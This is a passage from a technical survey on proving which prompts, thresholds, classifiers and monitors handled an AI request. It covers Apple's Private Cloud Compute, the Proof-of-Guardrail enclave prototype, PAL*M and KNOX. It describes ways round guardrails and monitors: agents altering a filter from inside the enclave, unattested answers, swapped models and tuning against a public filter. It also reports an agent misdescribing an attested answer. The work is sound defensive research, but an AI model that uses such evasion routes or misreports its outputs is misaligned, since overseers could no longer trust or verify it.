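Whether it stays in force depends on what can change while a machine runs. Meta says that the machine loads the application's container once, at start-up, and must restart to load another version. This prevents the container from changing between check and use. The white paper does not state the same rule for prompts and thresholds, but it suggests one. Their proofs arrive through a channel that closes before the first request, while a second channel stays open for files that need refreshing, such as the revocation list. If thresholds follow the same rule, an operator could not switch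 from 0.80 to 0.95 at 09:05, a change that Linux file measurement would miss, unless the measured program had a function for changing the number in memory.

According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, phones did not reuse connections in 2025, so a connection was almost the same thing as a request. In the current design, a phone can use the attested connection to agree on a secret and then derive further keys from that secret for live calls or chats, so one check may cover a long conversation. Meta describes the tests for expiry and revocation as part of setting up a connection, so a prompt that Meta revokes partway through a conversation might stay in use until the conversation ends.

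WhatsApp users who turn on in-app reports, which are off by default, can export a file that looks like a request record. It lists each request's identifier, time, messages and answer, alongside the attestation report, the hashes of items loaded on the server and Cloudflare's signatures. The file covers every machine that processed the data, so users can learn more from it about the machines behind the Orchestrator than they could from the 2025 connection check.

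The phone assembles this file itself, and no server signs the request's identifier together with the configuration that produced the answer. A user who trusts their own phone can reasonably conclude that the listed machines handled the request. But they could not prove it to a court or a newspaper, because the attestation report would still be valid if they had edited the question or the answer before passing the file on.

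The file may also list prompts that the request didn't use. An Orchestrator can hold several prompts, such as the separate ones for long and short conversations in the auditors' example, and its program picks one for each request. The proofs cover the whole set, so they don't show which prompt was picked. To show that, the Orchestrator would have to sign the chosen prompt's hash along with the hashes of the request and the answer.

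## Apple Private Cloud Compute: settings that can change while a node runs

Apple runs its smaller AI models on the user's iPhone, iPad or Mac and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a fleet of attested servers called nodes. Meta gives prompts and thresholds their own entries in WhatsApp's transparency log, whereas Apple's public promises are mostly about code. Apple also lets some settings change while a node is running, so a user may know which software handled a request without knowing how Apple had configured it.

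### From a logged release to an encrypted request

At first, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. Each node has a Secure Enclave, the same kind of separate security processor that iPhones contain, and a cut-down version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 post about the design, explains how a device decides which nodes to trust:

1. Apple adds the measurements of a new release to an append-only transparency log.
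2. A node starts, and its Secure Enclave loads a list of the code that may run there. Apple has signed this list and approved it for that particular node. Nobody can change it or add to it while the node runs.
3. A user's device asks for nodes. A load balancer, which doesn't know who the user is, suggests a few that are likely to be free.
4. The device checks each node's certificate and compares the node's attested measurements with the log.
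5. The device encrypts the request so that only nodes that passed these checks can read it.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write this kind of rule as

`A(B) = VerifyAttestation( m(B) ) ∧ m(B) ∈ L`

Here *B* is the software on the node, *m(B)* is its measurement, *L* is the log, and ∧ means "and". If a setting is not part of *m(B)*, the rule gives the same result for every value of that setting. Husain and Nguyen simulated software that passed such checks while secretly keeping image data. They say the log makes it harder to replace a release unnoticed. The log does not establish how each runtime configuration, model or code-free package treats users' data.

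Apple promises to log the measurements of all code that runs on PCC, and it protects model files against tampering in the same way as code. A system prompt or a filter threshold is neither code nor a model, so it is unclear from these promises whether the attestation covers one that a node receives after starting.

Outsiders can examine the code after some delay. Apple publishes each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. A device could therefore accept a release up to 90 days before researchers can get the image. Apple also offers a virtual research environment, which runs slightly modified node software on a Mac. But as *OpenPcc* points out, researchers cannot rebuild the images, because Apple has published only part of the source code and build process. They have to work largely from compiled programs, which are much harder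 to read than source code.

### Settings that change between restarts

Apple's security guide for PCC has a page called "Runtime Configuration and Assets". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded the guide's contents list with a short description of each page. According to its description, this page covers how Apple can manage a node's behaviour between restarts through properties that can change at runtime and files distributed from the cloud. Separate appendices cover the node's configuration parameters, the services that read changeable settings, and the contents of the attestation bundle. The descriptions confirm that Apple can change settings on a running node, but they are too short to show which settings, within what limits, or whether a change would appear in the attestation.

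Under the 2024 design, Apple's staff must not be able to give themselves more access to a running node, for instance by loading extra software. Nodes have no remote shell and cannot enter Developer Mode. They have no general logging system, so only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave the node. No runtime setting should be able to undo these restrictions.

All these restrictions protect the secrecy of users' data. The operator of the example service could follow all of them and still raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 or replace the system prompt P. Configuration is a recognised weak point for secrecy too, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) offers rewards for finding configuration flaws that could expose data.

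The guide's contents list also describes how nodes check one another's attestations on behalf of a user's device. With this arrangement, the monitor M could run on its own node, and users would depend on the first node's software to check that node's attestation, much as WhatsApp users depend on the Orchestrator.

### A signature check that seemed to be off

PCC has no public interface for outside programs, so Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, studied it from the user's end. They turned off the system protections on a Mac mini, asked the Notes app to summarise a text and watched the messages between Apple's background programs. They then confirmed that a research iPhone worked the same way. Apple's devices used the published protocol, with some deviations in how they handled access tokens.

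Some of the configuration comes from the device. Each request specifies a model, a tokenizer, a language and an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task. In one experiment, the researchers also changed the system prompt. A prompt sent from the device is easier to check than Grok's was, because a researcher who controls the device can read it before encryption. They would still need to examine the node's software to check that it doesn't add or replace text.

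The device also decides whether to use PCC, and does not tell the user. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, while summarising went to a node. Users can view a report of past requests. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) notes that such reports can show a request's route and attestation, but that a report exported afterwards does not prove that the user was told beforehand. The attestation in such a report could identify a runtime setting only if it covered that setting.

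The most relevant finding for configuration came from tests on access tokens. A device has a long-lived token, which shows that it may use PCC, and a supply of one-time tokens for individual requests. It sends a one-time token to Apple's gateway and puts the long-lived token inside the encrypted request, where only the node can read it. Dittmar and colleagues altered the tokens stored on the Mac and recorded which requests still worked:

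| Tokens sent | Did the request work? |
|---|---|
| Valid tokens from another Mac | Yes |
| One-time token past its expiry time | No |
| One-time token used before | Yes, between 2 and 5 times |
| Long-lived token replaced entirely with zeros | No |
| Zeros in the long-lived token's challenge or key identifier | No |
| Zeros in its type, nonce and signature | Yes |

The last result conflicts with Apple's published source code for its nodes, which verifies the signature. A row of zeros is not a valid signature, so the node apparently did not check it. Dittmar and colleagues infer that the check exists but does not currently seem to be active, and they don't say why. The first result also contradicts Apple's documentation, which states that PCC verifies that a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it.

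The immediate damage is small because an attacker still needs a valid one-time token. Apple includes the long-lived token so that it can act against abuse in future, and an attacker might then use the missing check to evade those measures.

The cause is still unknown, and it matters more to anyone trying to verify a configuration. A setting may have turned the check off, or the program on the node may differ from the published source. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and outsiders cannot rebuild the program to compare. They could search the released image for the check and for a switch that controls it. If they found a switch, they could test each position in the research environment, but they would still need evidence of its position on Apple's own nodes.

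A disabled safety filter would be harder to notice than a disabled token check. The researchers knew that their altered token was invalid, so a successful request showed them that the check was disabled. A user who receives an answer doesn't know whether the filter scored the message or what the score was.

Dittmar and colleagues found some evidence that the main model stayed the same. They repeated selected benchmark questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results, even though a new model had been announced in January. This test would probably have revealed a new model, but not a change to a threshold that none of the questions came near.

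### Limits compared with hashes

An operator that wants to adjust settings on running machines can give users two kinds of assurance. It can hash each setting and include the hash in the attestation, as Phala does for the deployment file in dstack. Or it can write limits into the measured program, which rejects any value outside them.

Suppose the example service's filter program accepts thresholds from 0.60 to 0.80. Whatever the operator does within that range, the filter will block every message that scores 0.80 or above and pass every message below 0.60. Compare this with a service that has no limits but reported a hash of its threshold, 0.80, at nine o'clock:

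| Message's score | What a user knows with the limits | What a user knows with the nine o'clock hash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | Blocked | Blocked, unless the threshold has since risen above 0.88 |
| 0.70 | Nothing | Passed, unless the threshold has since fallen to 0.70 or below |
| 0.40 | Passed | Passed, unless the threshold has since fallen to 0.40 or below |

The main advantage of limits is that they hold even if the setting changes between check and use. The operator can change the threshold a minute after the attestation, and the promise about the 0.88 message still holds as long as the program stays intact. This is useful for long conversations, which PCC now supports over a persistent connection. The operator can also tighten the filter as soon as attackers find a way past it, without publishing a new release. Attackers who read the code learn only the range, not the exact threshold.

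The middle row shows the disadvantage. If 2% of messages score between 0.60 and 0.80, users cannot tell how the filter should treat them, and those may well be the messages they dispute. The operator could also use 0.60 on some nodes and 0.80 on others, and nobody could prove it. A narrower range reduces both problems but gives the operator less room to adjust the threshold.

Because a numerical limit doesn't help with prompts, a program could instead contain the hashes of three approved prompts and let a runtime setting select one. A user would then know that one of the three applied, and each new prompt would need a new release. For the monitor M, the program could let the operator change the share of conversations that M reads, but only above a fixed minimum, such as 10%.

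The limits can also be hard to review. Twenty independent on/off settings allow 2²⁰, or about a million, configurations, and two settings that are harmless separately may cause trouble together. A hash identifies one configuration, which a reviewer can examine by itself. The token experiment suggests also checking for a setting that turns off enforcement of the limits, because such a setting would make them useless.

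The best design for thresholds would probably use both methods. Users could see from limits in the code the worst that could happen during a connection, and an auditor could later use a record of each hashed value to find out what happened.

### Google Cloud and a second root of trust

When PCC runs on Apple silicon, Apple designs the chip, certifies its keys and operates the service. *OpenPcc* objects that this makes the operator its own root of trust. If Apple, or an insider with enough access, certified a key from a machine that was not a real node, that machine could report any measurement in the log, and a device could not independently detect this.

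Apple has tried to make this difficult by having several teams cross-check each server before a certificate is issued, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) has also published an audit report on its controls over the provisioning system. Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, treat the audit as evidence only about provisioning, not about how the AI service behaves. The audit would not cover a genuine node with an unexpected filter threshold.

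In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation of any component that could leak users' data if compromised relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet.

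An attacker should therefore have to compromise more than one vendor to fake such a component. But as Husain and Nguyen point out, users also depend on more companies' hardware, firmware and supply chains, so a serious bug could occur in more places.

The new arrangement makes less difference to settings, because Apple still approves all the software. If Apple approved a filter program that read its threshold after boot, the other vendors' signatures would help confirm that the program was genuine, but would not reveal the threshold. The program could record the threshold in a TDX register, but Apple's announcement does not mention runtime settings.

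Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It also promised researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, through its bounty programme. This could help them find out which settings Apple uses in production, provided that research mode doesn't change them.

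## Proof-of-Guardrail: showing that a safety filter ran

Someone who receives an answer from Apple's servers cannot tell whether a safety filter scored their message. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that can show this for filters whose code is public. Each answer comes with a signed document showing that a particular filter program handled it, while the developer keeps the rest of the system secret, including the system prompt. The paper uses "guardrail" to mean a filter or set of rules that checks what an AI agent writes and does.

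The prototype addresses a simple kind of cheating in which a developer advertises a filter, then switches it off to save money or runs a weaker version, and users cannot tell.

### From question to proof

The agent in the prototype is OpenClaw, an open-source program that can plan, use tools and answer messages by itself. It runs in a Nitro enclave, a virtual machine that takes its memory and processors from an ordinary rented server called the parent instance. The enclave has no permanent storage, and all its traffic to and from the outside world goes through a local socket to the parent, which the developer controls.

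Call the public wrapper program *f*, the guardrail *g*, the private agent *A*, the user's question *x* and the answer *r*. The system then works like this:

1. The developer builds an enclave image that contains *f*, *g* and the settings of *g*.
2. The enclave starts, and Nitro measures the image.
3. The developer loads *A*, with its system prompt, as a secret input. The measurement stays the same.
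4. A user sends *x*. A proxy inside *f* is the only language model server that the agent may use, and it applies *g* to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.
5. When *r* is ready, *f* asks Nitro for an attestation document that contains a hash of *x* and *r*.
6. The user checks AWS's signature, compares the measurement with the reference value and recomputes the hash.

Leaving out certificates and optional fields, the document is

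`Sign_AWS( m, Hash( x, r ), time )`

where *m* is the measurement. The hash goes in a field for user data, which holds at most 1,024 bytes according to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, so a long answer wouldn't fit but its hash always does. The method has a precedent outside AI. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* describes enclaves that jointly sign cryptocurrency payments and attach a hash of each message in the same way, because they don't trust the server that carries the messages.

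If the example service ran on this system with its threshold of 0.80 in the image, a user could know that the filter had applied 0.80 to their own message. This document is tied to one question and one answer, unlike WhatsApp's attestation, which supports a claim about a connection. The user could also give the question, the answer and the document to a journalist, who could repeat every check and would notice if the user had edited the question or the answer.

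### Vouching for an unmeasured agent

The developer could replace *A* between two questions without changing *m*. The proof still holds if *f* is well written, because anyone can read *f* and see that no answer gets a document until it has gone through *g*. The guarantee therefore holds for every possible *A*, much as a limit written into measured code holds for every threshold inside the limit.

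The proof depends on the agent being unable to bypass the filter *f*, but the prototype puts both in the same enclave. An agent that could run commands there might change the filter in memory. It might also send the attestation server text that the filter had never seen, since that server accepts any data a program gives it. In *ClawGuard*, a post announcing the prototype, Jin says explicitly that the proof is strong if nobody can execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave. The post lists stronger execution constraints as future work, so the prototype may not yet prevent such commands.

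Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to keep secret only prompts and other text that the machine cannot execute. That removes the most direct route, but OpenClaw is designed to use tools by following text instructions, so the wrapper would also have to withhold any tool that lets a prompt start a command in the enclave.

Trail of Bits would probably still object. In its advice on Nitro, the firm calls it pointless to separate components inside an enclave with Linux's access controls, and says developers should assume that if any one component is compromised, the whole enclave is.

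A safer design for a simple chatbot might leave the agent on the developer's own server and put only the wrapper and the filter in the enclave. The agent would send its draft answers to the wrapper, which would filter and attest them. A malicious agent could then write bad drafts but couldn't tamper with the filter. But the agent could also use tools while bypassing the filter, and for agents that spend money or run code, those tool calls may matter more than the text.

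### Which register to check

Nitro reports three hashes of the image's code:

| Register | Kernel and its command line | Start-up program | Wrapper and guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| PCR1 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| PCR2 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, from Sahara AI, where most of the researchers work, tells users to compare PCR2. This is a mistake, or at least an unnecessary risk, because the start-up program runs first and launches everything else. A developer could interfere with the filter by altering that program, and this would change PCR0 but not PCR2. Trail of Bits recommends checking PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2.

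The choice may have a practical reason. When the firm built Nitro's start-up program and driver from AWS's source code in 2024, the hashes did not match those of the precompiled files that AWS distributes. A user who rebuilt an entire image from source might therefore get a different PCR0 from the developer's, even if nobody had done anything wrong. Building with AWS's precompiled files avoids the mismatch but requires the user to trust them.

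### Proofs in a chat window

Jin and colleagues also ran the agent as a Telegram bot, with attestation as one of its skills. The bot can offer a proof when a question seems important, and the user can request the full document with a command.

The chat version leaves the input *x* out of the hash, which makes the proof much weaker. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a new token and gets an attested "Yes, that's a reasonable choice." The document shows that the filter program handled this sentence, but the question it answered might have been about a savings account. Because the developer runs the bot's account, they could have obtained the sentence by asking something harmless a few seconds earlier. The time in the document would reveal the reuse only if the answer were old. Including *x* in the hash fixes this, and so would a nonce chosen by the user, provided the wrapper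 ties it to the question.

In the paper's example conversation, the agent also wrongly tells the user that the document contains the exact response shown above. The displayed answer advises against investing "the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". A user who hashed the displayed answer would get a mismatch. This probably happens because the model writes the answer once as an input to the attestation tool and again for the user. The two versions have similar meanings here, but a user can rely only on the text in the document. It would be better for the wrapper to hash the final message directly, without involving a model.

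Because the bot attests only some answers, a developer could also send the others from an unfiltered machine and use the enclave only when someone asks for proof. Each proof covers one answer and provides little evidence about the rest of the conversation.

The proof for a saved answer can also expire. AWS says that an enclave's certificate expires three hours after issue, and AWS tells verifiers in its validation guide to check that the current date falls within the certificate's lifetime. A proof from Monday therefore fails this check on Tuesday. A journalist could instead check whether the certificate was valid at the time given in the document, but an attacker who later stole the signing key could backdate a forgery. Having an independent service timestamp the document on the day it is issued would solve this.

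### Tests, delays and costs

Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks, and verification caught every attempt:

| Change | Detected | How |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 | Different measurement |
| A random byte of the document | 100 of 100 | Invalid signature |
| The answer shown to the user | 100 of 100 | Different hash |

These results show that the team implemented the checks correctly. They are not strong evidence of security, because hashes and signatures are designed to catch these changes. The tests do not cover the harder cases, in which an agent attacks the wrapper from inside the enclave, someone modifies the start-up program or, in the chat version, someone swaps the question.

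The team measured delays with GPT-5.1 as the main model and two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, checked whether messages were safe, and Loki, an open-source fact checker, searched the web to verify claims.

| Average time | In the enclave | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing an answer, safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
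| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing an answer, factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, but that covers only the two safety rows; the average across all four rows is 30%. Most of the increase comes from encryption and from passing network traffic through proxies. Times varied between messages by more than the enclave added on average, so users might not notice the added time. They would be more likely to notice that the prototype displays each answer all at once instead of word by word, because the filter waits for the full text.

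Producing an attestation document took about 98 ms and checking it about 5 ms. This is fast enough for a chatbot to include a fresh attestation with every answer, especially if it also runs a 20-second fact check. Faster methods exist for busier services. In *KNOX* (2026), a hardware attestation took about 4 ms and a signature about 0.1 ms.

The server costs $0.192 an hour, while a small server that could run OpenClaw without an enclave costs $0.0104. It costs 18.5 times as much mainly because the whole system has to fit in memory. That comes to about $140 a month instead of $8, before the cost of the models. The difference would put off a hobbyist but hardly matters to a company selling financial advice.

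### What the document covers

Suppose the operator of the example service moved it to this system, with the filter program and its threshold in the image and the models behind outside services, as in the prototype. A user who checked PCR0 and the full hash could establish the following:

| Part | Location | What the user can know about their request |
|---|---|---|
| Filter program and the threshold 0.80 | Measured image | Both applied |
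| Classifier C | Outside API | The program requested a score from a named service |
| System prompt P | Secret agent | Only the lines that the wrapper adds |
| Monitor M, if it runs before the answer | Outside API | The program called it |
| Monitor M, if it runs hours later | Outside API | At most that the program is written to call it |

The largest gap is that users can't check the private prompt. Sahara AI illustrates the system with a fictional investment adviser that is secretly prompted to promote its owner's stock. In the protected version, measured code adds a public instruction to be factual and balanced and to recommend a licensed adviser. The user can verify that this instruction was present, but the private prompt remains and could contradict it. If the fact checker misses an exaggerated claim, the promotional answer still gets a valid proof.

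The wrapper could narrow this gap without publishing the prompt. Nitro has spare registers that software can extend and then lock, and its attestation documents list the locked ones. The wrapper could add a hash of the prompt to a spare register and lock it before the first question. Users could then compare prompt hashes, as they can on WhatsApp. Unlike the Intel register that dstack uses, a locked register accepts no further entries, so the wrapper would have to restart the enclave to record a new prompt.

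### A classifier behind an API

Jin and colleagues called Llama Guard 3 through the gateway OpenRouter. The measured code contains the address and the name of the model. The wrapper can also require the gateway's genuine certificate, which would stop the developer from redirecting the call. But the document doesn't include a measurement of the classifier's weights, so the user has to trust whoever runs the classifier. The team acknowledges this and leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside services.

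*IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that a provider can save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or heavily compressing the advertised one. For a safety filter, a small loss of accuracy could let more dangerous messages through while every proof remained valid. Testing from outside is easier here than it was for Grok because Llama Guard's weights are public, so a tester can run a genuine copy for comparison. But it is still unreliable against a determined provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that statistical tests lose much of their power if the provider swaps the model for only a random share of requests, and that a provider can recognise known test questions and answer them with the advertised model.

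The wrapper also has to handle failed calls to the classifier safely. The developer's parent instance carries the traffic and can block it, so if the wrapper released answers whenever the classifier failed to respond, the developer could get unfiltered answers attested. A reviewer should therefore check that the wrapper withholds each answer until it receives a score.

Running the classifier inside a measured environment would remove the need to trust the API provider. The program would check the weights against a hash stored in the image, as in the dstack example. PCR0 would then identify the weights indirectly, so a user could know that a particular version of C had scored their message.

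On Nitro this would be slow. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave to produce verifiable safety test results. Llama Guard 3 is a modified version of the same model, according to OpenRouter's *Llama Guard 3 8B* (2025), so the figures should be a fair guide:

| | Nitro enclave | Ordinary GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
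| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much, mostly because it ran on ordinary processors. On those processors, a five-token verdict would take nearly three seconds, while the whole check takes about half a second through the API. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the weights to 4 bits each to save memory, which probably explains part of the lower score. A compressed classifier has a different hash from the original and may make different mistakes, so published accuracy figures should be for the version that runs.

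GPUs with their own attestation are a better option for large classifiers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system where a verifier checks separate reports for an Intel TDX virtual machine and the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU both protect the weights while the model runs. The wrapper could stay in its enclave and check these reports before sending the classifier any data. Users would then rely on the wrapper to make that check.

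### When the filter runs and fails

Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Their own results for Llama Guard 3 show why. On unsafe content it had a precision of 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged were really unsafe, and a recall of 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe ones. The F1 score combines the two:

`F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / ( 0.59 + 0.54 ) = 0.56`

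The filter would miss 46 out of 100 unsafe messages, and an answer to any of them could come with a valid document. Loki did better at detecting false claims, with an F1 of 0.76, but it wrongly rejected 39% of the true ones.

These errors occurred on ordinary test data, without anyone trying to fool the filter. A malicious developer could cause worse failures, because the filter has to be public for users to know what it does, while the prompt is private. The developer could study the filter, test against a copy as often as they like and adjust the agent until misleading answers pass, and the user would still see only the filter's name and a valid proof.

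Most people will not evaluate a filter themselves. The researchers say users should demand proofs only for guardrails that count as best practice, and the community should decide which ones qualify through research, shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* adds that the system rules out the easiest forms of cheating and leaves a narrower problem that researchers can work on publicly.

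This is a reasonable answer to careless developers and those who would simply have switched the filter off. It is less convincing for malicious developers, because an approved filter gives them a fixed target. Public benchmarks may not identify the best filters either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models. The model with the highest overall score was right on 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of prompts written for the study. Part of this drop is misleading, because the public set included 500 harmless conversations while the new set was almost entirely attacks. But the ranking also changed, and two models with mediocre overall scores did best on the new prompts. The exact order is uncertain because there were only 145 new prompts. A community that chose its approved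 filter from a public leaderboard could easily choose badly, so it would need to keep some test prompts secret and replace them regularly.

A community would also have to approve something that users can check. A benchmark evaluates a classifier, but PCR0 identifies a complete image, including the wrapper, settings and error-handling code, so the community would have to approve whole images. The private agent isn't part of the image, so thousands of developers could use the same image with the same PCR0, and reviewers would only have to examine it once.

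Someone would have to maintain the list as researchers found weaknesses. AWS describes a "notary" service for this kind of job, which accepts a new measurement only when enough authorised people have signed it and records who submitted what. A guardrail community could use one to add a repaired image and withdraw the old one within hours. The proof-checking software would have to fetch the current list automatically, because hardly any chatbot users will compare 96-digit hashes by hand.

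## Tying a configuration to one request: PAL*M, KNOX and AEX

In the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype, the document that accompanies each answer identifies the filter program, but not the developer's prompt or the classifier's weights. A request record, the signed statement that ties an answer to its configuration, can identify all of these. Three research designs from 2026, PAL\*M, KNOX and AEX, each supply some of the parts of a request record.

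### A record for one message

Suppose one measured program in one TEE assembles the prompt, runs the classifier C and the monitor M, and sends the answer. The program creates a signing key pair at start-up, and its attestation report covers the public key, so it doesn't need a new hardware report for each answer.

A user sends a message with a fresh nonce. C scores the message at 0.31 and the draft answer at 0.12, M raises no alarm, and the program sends the answer with this record (the hashes are invented and shortened):

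```
request      3c1a…   hash of nonce and message
answer       8e07…   hash of the text sent to the user
prompt       a41f…   hash of P
block_at     0.80
classifier   77de…   hash of C
scores       0.31 (message), 0.12 (answer)
monitor      09b3…   hash of M; no alarm
decision     answered
counter      17      seventeenth record on this connection
signature    …
```

The user's device checks the signature, recomputes the first two hashes and compares the prompt, threshold, classifier and monitor with what the operator has announced. Each field exposes a different trick:

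| Field | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Request | An old record, or a record for an easier question |
| Answer | A change to the answer after the filter scored it |
| Prompt | A different system prompt for this user |
| Threshold | A looser filter for this message |
| Classifier and scores | A weaker classifier, or none |
| Monitor | A conversation that M never read |
| Decision | An answer to a message that scored 0.88 |
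| Counter | Several signed answers, of which the operator sent only one |

The operator can still try out another prompt on 5% of its traffic, but the affected users will see a different hash.

Users may want to keep records and show them to others, which could look like a replay. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* therefore separates verifying a record, which anyone can do repeatedly, from confirming a given request, which a client can do only once. A journalist could verify record 17 next year, but the user's device would reject it as the answer to a second message.

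Printing the scores lets an attacker see that rewording a message is working, for example when its score falls from 0.86 to 0.81. The program could instead sign a hash of the scores and a random value, and reveal both only to an auditor. Users would then have to trust that the measured code compared the score with 0.80 correctly.

They depend on that code anyway, since a program could write 0.80 in the record and apply 0.95. It could also contain a second route to the user that skips C and M but still produces a normal-looking record, and no field in the record can reveal this.

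### PAL\*M: hashes of a model call

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that attests one operation at a time, such as fine-tuning a model, running a benchmark or answering a question. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. For a single question, the evidence consists of

`H( question ), H( model ), H( tokenizer ), H( answer ), GPU report`

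The tokenizer turns text into the numbers a model reads. For a chat session, the system adds a hash of the history, which is an ordered list of every question and answer so far. A model's answer depends on the earlier conversation, and an operator could have inserted a false turn. A user who has saved the conversation can recompute the hash to check for this.

The program copies its inputs into protected memory and then hashes them. It joins the operation's name, the verifier's challenge and the hashes, and passes the result to the processor as report data, presumably after hashing it to fit the 64-byte field.

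A language model's output is usually partly random, so an operator could ask the same question ten times and publish the answer it likes best. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue nonces that expire, or accept only proofs of whole sessions. An expiry time leaves the operator less time to try again, but the program would also have to reject nonces it had already used. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that a third party also can't rerun the model and expect the same output, so a record shows where an answer came from but not that it was the only answer the model could have given. A classifier's output normally isn't random, so an auditor with a copy of C could rerun it and expect a score very close to 0.31.

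The extra time in PAL\*M comes mostly from hashing:

| Model | One question, without and with PAL\*M | 50 questions, without and with PAL\*M | Hashing time, 1 and 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (15 GB) | 14.5 s, 43.3 s | 227.0 s, 256.2 s | 27.2 s, 28.3 s |
| Gemma-3-4B (8 GB) | 22.1 s, 40.6 s | 471.2 s, 489.7 s | 16.3 s, 17.5 s |
| Phi-4-Mini (7 GB) | 13.4 s, 29.9 s | 232.7 s, 249.4 s | 14.6 s, 15.7 s |

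The paper gives Llama's overheads as shares of the total time: 66% for one question and 11% for the session. One question took almost three times as long with PAL\*M as without it, and the session took 13% longer. Hashing 50 questions takes only about a second more than hashing one, so nearly all of the added time must go to hashing the weights. A server that hashed its weights once, when it loaded them, would avoid most of this overhead.

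PAL\*M has no separate field for a system prompt, a filter or a monitor. An operator could treat the system prompt P as part of the question, but then a user who doesn't know P couldn't recompute the hash. C is easier to add, because it produces its verdict in another model call. The hash of the answer would link the two proofs, because it would appear as the main model's output in one and as C's input in the other. Neither proof would cover the comparison with the 0.80 threshold, because it happens outside both calls.

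The team also used Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, and confirmed that the protocol meets its security goals. They modeled the program inside the virtual machine as trusted, so the result doesn't establish that a given program hashes what it uses.

### A secret prompt in a grant decision

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design that does cover the prompt. A funding agency uses a language model to help score proposals and keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. An applicant who appeals still needs assurance that the agency applied the rules it had adopted.

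Bicakci's design covers the prompt and the rules twice. The TEE's measurement includes both, and the agency publishes the approved hashes in a transparency log when it adopts the policy. For each proposal, the program then builds the complete text for the model,

`input = system prompt ‖ scoring rules ‖ separator ‖ proposal`

and hashes it. It signs this hash together with the evaluation, the hash of the original file, the measurement and a timestamp, using a key that the attestation report certifies.

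Adding the hash of the complete input to the example service's record would be valuable, because it would also cover instructions that other code had added to P, as in Grok's July incident. Only someone who knows P can recompute this hash, so the field is for auditors and appeal boards.

The design is less convincing in two places. Software outside the TEE converts each proposal to plain text and removes hidden instructions, so an appeal board has to repeat the conversion from the original file to check that nothing else was lost. The signed record also has no counter, so the agency could evaluate a proposal five times and file the result it preferred, and that record would pass every check. Bicakci has not reported a working system or any measurements.

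### KNOX: a signature for each decision

*KNOX* comes closest to recording what a filter decided. Its purpose is to let regulators test AI agents before release, and it handles each task roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's prompt and writes a policy. This lists the tool calls the agent should make, in order, along with the relevant laws, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system) and the conditions for stopping. The program signs the policy together with the prompt.
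2. The agent, a second model, proposes a tool call.
3. A checking program compares the call with the next one in the policy and applies the other rules.
4. It allows or blocks the call, and signs the call, the rules and the verdict.
5. It adds the result to a hash chain.

With *m(i)* as the hash of entry *i*, the chain is

`c(i) = H( c(i−1) ‖ i ‖ m(i) )`

As with a TDX register, the final value depends on all the entries and their order. At the end of the run, one hardware report covers this value, the structure of the run and the public key used to verify the signatures on the entries.

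The legal check resembles a safety filter. A judge model reads a description of each data disclosure and decides whether the law allows it. The signed statement contains the description, the text of the law, the hash of the judge's weights, its prompt template and its verdict. For the example service, the statement would contain the message, the hash of C, the score, the threshold and the decision. The researchers say that KNOX also supports ordinary chatbots, with a judge in place of the policy, but they tested only agents.

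The evaluation used simulated tools, a pool of 400 test cases and three agent models. The checks for unexpected tool calls made no errors. The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the models, but only 81.8% of those by Gemma-3-12B. It allowed the rest, and these incorrect verdicts still carried valid signatures.

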